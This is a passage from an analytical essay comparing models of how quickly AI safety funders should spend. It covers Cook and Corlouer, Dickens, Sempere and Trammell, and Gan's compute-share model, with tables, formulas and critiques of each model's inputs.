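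They compared the best plan with spending a constant 4% a year. At medium difficulty, the best plan raises the chance of success by 39% if the median date for AI arrival is 2030, 15% if it is 2040 and 12% if it is 2050. These are relative gains, so 39% would turn a 20% chance into 28%. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, the gain is less than 2%. Spending what the fund earns does better than the constant 4%, and the best plan usually beats that rule by only 5–15%.

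The size of the fund matters more. Halving it lowers the probability of success from 32% to 22%, a relative loss of 31%.

### Checking the spending rates by hand

The constant-hazard formula from earlier, (c − ηr)/(1 − η), gives values surprisingly close to these results. For research, the calculation adds the 2% discount rate to the highest hazard on each log-normal timeline and uses 8.5% for growth, the value Cook and Corlouer's growth rate eventually reaches.

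The calculation also needs a term for the decline in how much influence a dollar buys. Under Cook's guesses, a dollar bought a third less influence in 2022 than in 2017, a fall of about 8% a year. This has much the same effect as adding 8 percentage points to the annual hazard rate, because both reduce the value of spending later.

| Median arrival | Highest hazard | Share for research | Share for influence | Average of the two | Cook and Corlouer, medium difficulty |
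|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 14.5% | 20% | 29% | 24% | 30% |
| 2040 | 4.5% | 6% | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| 2050 | 3.1% | 4% | 14% | 9% | 10% |

The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores the S-shaped curve and treats the hazard as constant. But it still shows why the spending rates are high. If influence did not get more expensive, the averages would be 19%, 6% and 4%. For a 2030 median, the main reason to spend quickly is that AI may arrive soon. For the later medians, about half of the recommended spending comes from a guess that influence will get more expensive.

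Cook and Corlouer found that the best spending rate falls when the fund grows more slowly. Under the simple formula, the rate rises instead, because waiting earns less. A likely reason for the difference is that a slowly growing fund has less money throughout the period, and in their model the best plan for a poorer fund is to save for longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

### How much rests on guesses

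The model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose their values and wrote, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." So in November 2022 he drew nearly all of the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible, and looked for spending rules that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after.

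These rates are far below 35% and not far above what funders were spending. The simulation used few samples. It also let the funder spend money after a fire alarm, a late warning that AI is about to arrive, which is a reason to save some. Still, for someone who does not know which cell of the earlier table is right, the result is a better guide than any single cell.

The estimated benefit of a fire alarm is unreliable. Cook and Corlouer calculated that an alarm six months ahead, with a tenth of the fund available to spend, would raise the chance of success by 36%. But a commenter noticed that the value of late spending depends on the unit of money, because the model calculates research by raising spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If a funder spends $800 million a year, counting in millions gives 800^0.3 = 7.4 units of research a year before the alarm and 800^0.05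 = 1.4 after it. Counting in billions gives 0.94 before and 0.99 after, which makes late spending look slightly better. Cook replied, correctly, that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the error does not affect them.

The same commenter thought the mistakes made the numbers unreliable, but that the general approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which makes the problem game-theoretic. Cook thought that AI safety funders share a goal closely enough for the single-funder version to work.

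Another commenter thought it would clearly be a terrible idea for funders to lower their standards enough to spend so much more, and asked which part of the model was wrong. The most likely error is the assumption that there is always another project only slightly worse than the last. Real funders can run out of good projects, or damage their reputation by paying for bad ones. Cook and Corlouer mention a related problem. Grantmakers can create more good projects over time, so returns may diminish less steeply later, but their model holds the exponents constant.

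The modelers considered research by outsiders their model's biggest omission, especially for long timelines. Leaving it out does no harm if outsiders do little research, but if they do a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who expects AI soon should sometimes save for the chance that it comes late. In their example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success if AI came immediately is only 0.1%. Early spending cannot raise that chance much, but if AI takes decades, saving might eventually fund enough work to reach the point where further effort raises it quickly. The result also depends on a low discount rate and on research being an easy substitute for influence, and Cook and Corlouer advise against this strategy in most cases.

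### Spending capacity on work that goes out of date

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to the problem of a growing field. Its resource is capacity, K, which includes people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge as well as money. The community can let capacity grow or use it up on direct work, C, such as putting safety ideas into current systems:

K′ = rK − x

C′ = c(t) · x^0.3 − 0.5C

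Capacity grows at 40% a year at first and eventually at 20%. The value of direct work decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, so 61% is left after one year and 37% after two. The post's figure of 37% after one year is a mistake. The probability of success is an S-shaped function of C.

If the median arrival date for AI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up no more than about 3% of capacity a year in the early years. If the median is 2030, it uses up 5–10%. In all nine combinations of timeline and difficulty, the heaviest use begins after the most likely arrival date. A commenter found this "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it counted as a reductio against the model.

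I think the result is less strange than it sounds. By the earlier rule, work that quickly goes out of date should peak after the likeliest arrival date, which on a log-normal timeline comes long before the median. The curves that Cook and Corlouer fitted have these likeliest dates:

| Median arrival | Likeliest arrival |
|---|---|
| 2030 | About 2024 |
| 2040 | About 2027 |
| 2050 | About 2033 |

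A plan based on a median AI arrival date of 2040 could therefore start its heaviest work in 2028, 12 years before the median but after the most likely arrival date.

The objection applies more strongly to the inputs. Assuming that capacity grows by at least 20% a year for the rest of the century makes waiting attractive for a very long time, but no field of people could grow that fast for that long. A log-normal curve also starts at zero, so it gives almost no chance of AI arriving in the first year or so. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a higher probability of arrival in the next few years would raise early spending.

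The model also removes researchers from K when they do direct work, as if they were money being spent. The train-or-research model describes a field better in that respect, although it doesn't account for work going out of date.

### The value of a better forecast

Cook's (2022) follow-up post that December, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. Cook asked how much a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong timeline would gain by switching to the right plan.

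According to the post's summary, a funder who moves from the medium timeline to the short one gains 40%, and a funder who moves from short to medium gains 20%. The worked example has the larger gain in the other direction:

| Correct timeline | Success with the wrong plan | Success with the right plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 17.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| Medium | 12.7% | 17.2% | 35% |

In the alternate model, the gains are 18% and 45%. Cook also writes that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, which agrees with the example, so the summary probably has its two figures swapped. The asymmetry makes sense because a funder who saved too much can start spending faster as soon as the forecast changes, but one who spent too fast cannot get the money back.

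A funder gains almost nothing by revising its plan when its credence in the short timeline changes by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when that credence moves from 40% to 60%. Forecasting is therefore most useful to funders who hold an extreme view and might be persuaded to change it. Funders who already spread their credence widely can make a reasonable plan without knowing which timeline is right.

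In 2022, funders were spending at a lower rate than even the medium timeline called for, so Cook thought a small increase made sense on either view.

### When leftover money still has value

The log-normal model that earlier sections used for labour comes from Michael Dickens's post *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (also titled *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*). In his model, everyone dies if AI arrives before funders have paid for enough safety research. The amount required is unknown and also follows a log-normal distribution. Once a decade, funders choose how much to spend.

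The best rates are low:

| Median wait for AI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | Up to 3% a year, highest within a few decades of the median |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The spending rate in Dickens's model never goes above 5%, even with AI expected within a decade, mainly because leftover money still has value. If the AI is safe, the funders can spend that money on other good things, and the benefit is the logarithm of the amount left. Leftover money has no value in Cook and Corlouer's model. It also had none in an earlier draft of Dickens's model, where the best plan spent a much larger part of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it.

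As Dickens describes it, the model values extinction at zero and survival at the logarithm of the remaining money, so the unit of money affects how much better survival is. For a fund of $1 billion, the logarithm is 20.7 in dollars and 6.9 in millions of dollars. Giving up half of the fund therefore reduces the value of survival by 3% in the first case and 10% in the second. The 5% ceiling is not robust, but the direction of the result is more so, since in both of Dickens's versions spending should be faster when AI is likely to come sooner.

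### A social movement with a very long future

Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, asked a broader question about effective altruism, modeling a movement with both money and people. People can do direct work, recruit others or earn money to donate, and money can pay for direct work or recruitment.

They assume that recruitment has diminishing returns. In a draft from September 2020, doubling both the people and the money devoted to recruitment brings in only 36% more recruits. Without such an assumption, the best plan could be for recruits to recruit more recruits in an almost instant loop. Similarly, in the train-or-research model with constant returns, the best plan can be for a field to train forever.

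Sempere and Trammell's main results describe the distant future of a "patient" movement. Its headcount settles at a constant level, as do the shares of people in direct work and recruitment. Spending on both keeps growing exponentially but at different rates, so one eventually takes nearly all of the money. They call the movement "Ponzi-esque" if that is recruitment and "single-minded" if it is direct work. In the long run, a patient movement generally does better to hire outside workers than to have its own members earn money to donate.

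The 2020 draft simulated a movement over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Nearly everyone in it earns money at first. During the first thousand years, the share of people in direct work rises to 40% and then begins to decline slowly. According to the draft, major religions and Confucianism are the right comparison for a movement on this path.

At the draft's yearly hazard of 0.5%, the movement has a 0.7% chance (e^(−5)) of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting 10,000. The long-run results therefore describe a state that the movement would almost certainly never reach.

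A higher hazard changes the plan completely. A movement counts as patient if its discount rate, which includes the yearly risk of catastrophe, is below r − γη, where γ is the growth rate of labour productivity. A higher η means that extra direct work loses value faster, the reverse of its meaning elsewhere. With the draft's figures, the limit is 6% − 3% × 0.9 = 3.3%. The hazard in Ord's forecast is well above that, at about 6% a year for the next decade. The discount rate could stay below the limit only under a forecast like the expert panel's, in which the hazard never exceeds 2.7%.

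Spending changes in the same way. In the draft, spending on direct work grows by 5.9% a year. The simple spending rule gives almost the same rate, (6% − 0.5%)/0.9 = 6.1%. The two differ slightly because direct work also needs people, whose wages rise. If the hazard is 6% instead of 0.5%, spending does not grow.

Sempere and Trammell noted that their model does not cover a movement that can itself reduce existential risk in the near term, or research that makes later work more efficient. Both are central to AI safety.

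### The safety share of an AI company's compute

Gan's 18-month model, in which the best plan is front-loaded, gives exact shares for safety. In these plans the extra computing power comes from customers:

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Best constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Best plan with one change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
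| Best plan with twelve stages | Over a third, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

All of the plans except the reference cost customers the same amount of service in total. Moving the work earlier therefore cuts the risk by nearly seven percentage points at no extra cost, and a single change of share achieves most of that. (Gan does not allow the share to go below 5%, so the final level is an assumption.)

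In the plan with one change, the share of compute used for safety is front-loaded, but the amount rises, drops sharply and then rises again. The share drops when AI capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint. In Gan's equations, this happens at about month 12, because progress is slow at first and then speeds up. By then total compute has quadrupled. If the company starts with 100 units, safety gets 26 units at first and 104 just before the change, then 20 just after it and 40 at the end.

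Early safety work protects against more of the danger, and it also takes less away from customers because the models are weaker and total compute is smaller. Gan also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so a 5% share produces as much learning per month at the start as at the end. If the part of safety research that needs compute progressed faster as total compute grew, one reason for front-loading would disappear.

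In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months however much of it goes to safety, but a mentor who does research today instead of training people reduces the number of researchers next year. A company can also move chips from customers to safety overnight, while a new researcher takes months or years to train. Gan's result therefore fits a field whose growth comes from outside better than one that has to train its own people. When growth comes from outside, research should start at once.

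### Why the results differ

| Model | Growth of the resource | Hazard | How long work lasts | Horizon | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer, main | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | Log-normal, medians 2030–2050 | Research loses 3% a year, influence 25% | 2100 | Spend about 5–35% of the fund a year |
| Cook and Corlouer, alternate | 40% a year, falling to 20% | Log-normal, medians 2030–2050 | Loses value at a rate of 50% a year | 2100 | Spend up to 10% of capacity a year at first, most after the likeliest arrival date |
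| Dickens | Return on investments | Log-normal, median wait of 10–100 years | Permanent | 200 years | Spend at most 5% a year |
| Sempere and Trammell, with the 2020 figures | 6% a year for money | 0.5% a year | Benefits count when the work happens | No end date | Build up money first, then shift to direct work |
| Gan | Compute doubles every six months | Up to a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months | Permanent | 18 months of danger | Front-load safety's share |

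For a 2030 median, one of Cook and Corlouer's two models gives an answer of about 30% a year and the other gives 5–10%. Their different growth assumptions are the largest cause of this gap. In the main model, the hazard climbs to 14.5%, well above the fund's eventual growth rate, so waiting stops being worthwhile after a few years. In the alternate model, capacity always grows by at least 20%.

The models' timelines also share a median but differ in spread, with the alternate model's being wider. The main model's timeline has a 25% chance of arrival by 2027, while the alternate model's has a 75% chance by 2040 and a hazard that never goes much above 10%. Two funders who agree on the median date can therefore need different plans. The durability of the work adds to this difference, since work that soon goes out of date is worth little if AI arrives much later.

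Dickens's model differs from the main model mostly in how it values leftover money, which is not an assumption about AI. The rising cost of influence adds to the difference, because the funders in Dickens's model buy only research. Sempere and Trammell differ from the main model in the hazard and time horizon they assume. The movement they model expects to last for centuries, so it can spend decades building up money.

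### Inputs that events have overtaken

The timelines have changed most. In October 2022, the Metaculus forecast that Cook and Corlouer used had a median of 2040 and quartiles of 2030 and 2072. The median is now April 2030. That is close to their shortest case, but the date was eight years away then and is less than three and a half years away now. This implies a 21% hazard, for which the hand calculation above gives a spending rate of about 33% a year. For the expert panel's highest hazard, 2.7%, it gives about 8%.

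Their 20% growth rate is out of date too. Without Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which the collapse of FTX wiped out, the wealth they based it on had grown by only about 6–7% a year. The loss also affects their $4 billion starting fund, because they calculated it as a share of the community's total wealth.

Spending has since risen. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders had spent $198 million on AI safety research and $167 million on influence up to 2022. Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million in 2025, more than both combined, and plans to give $1 billion in 2026. Those amounts would be 10% and 25% of the original $4 billion, within the range that Cook and Corlouer recommended. Funders may still be spending too little, as they found, but showing this would require a new estimate of how much money is available.
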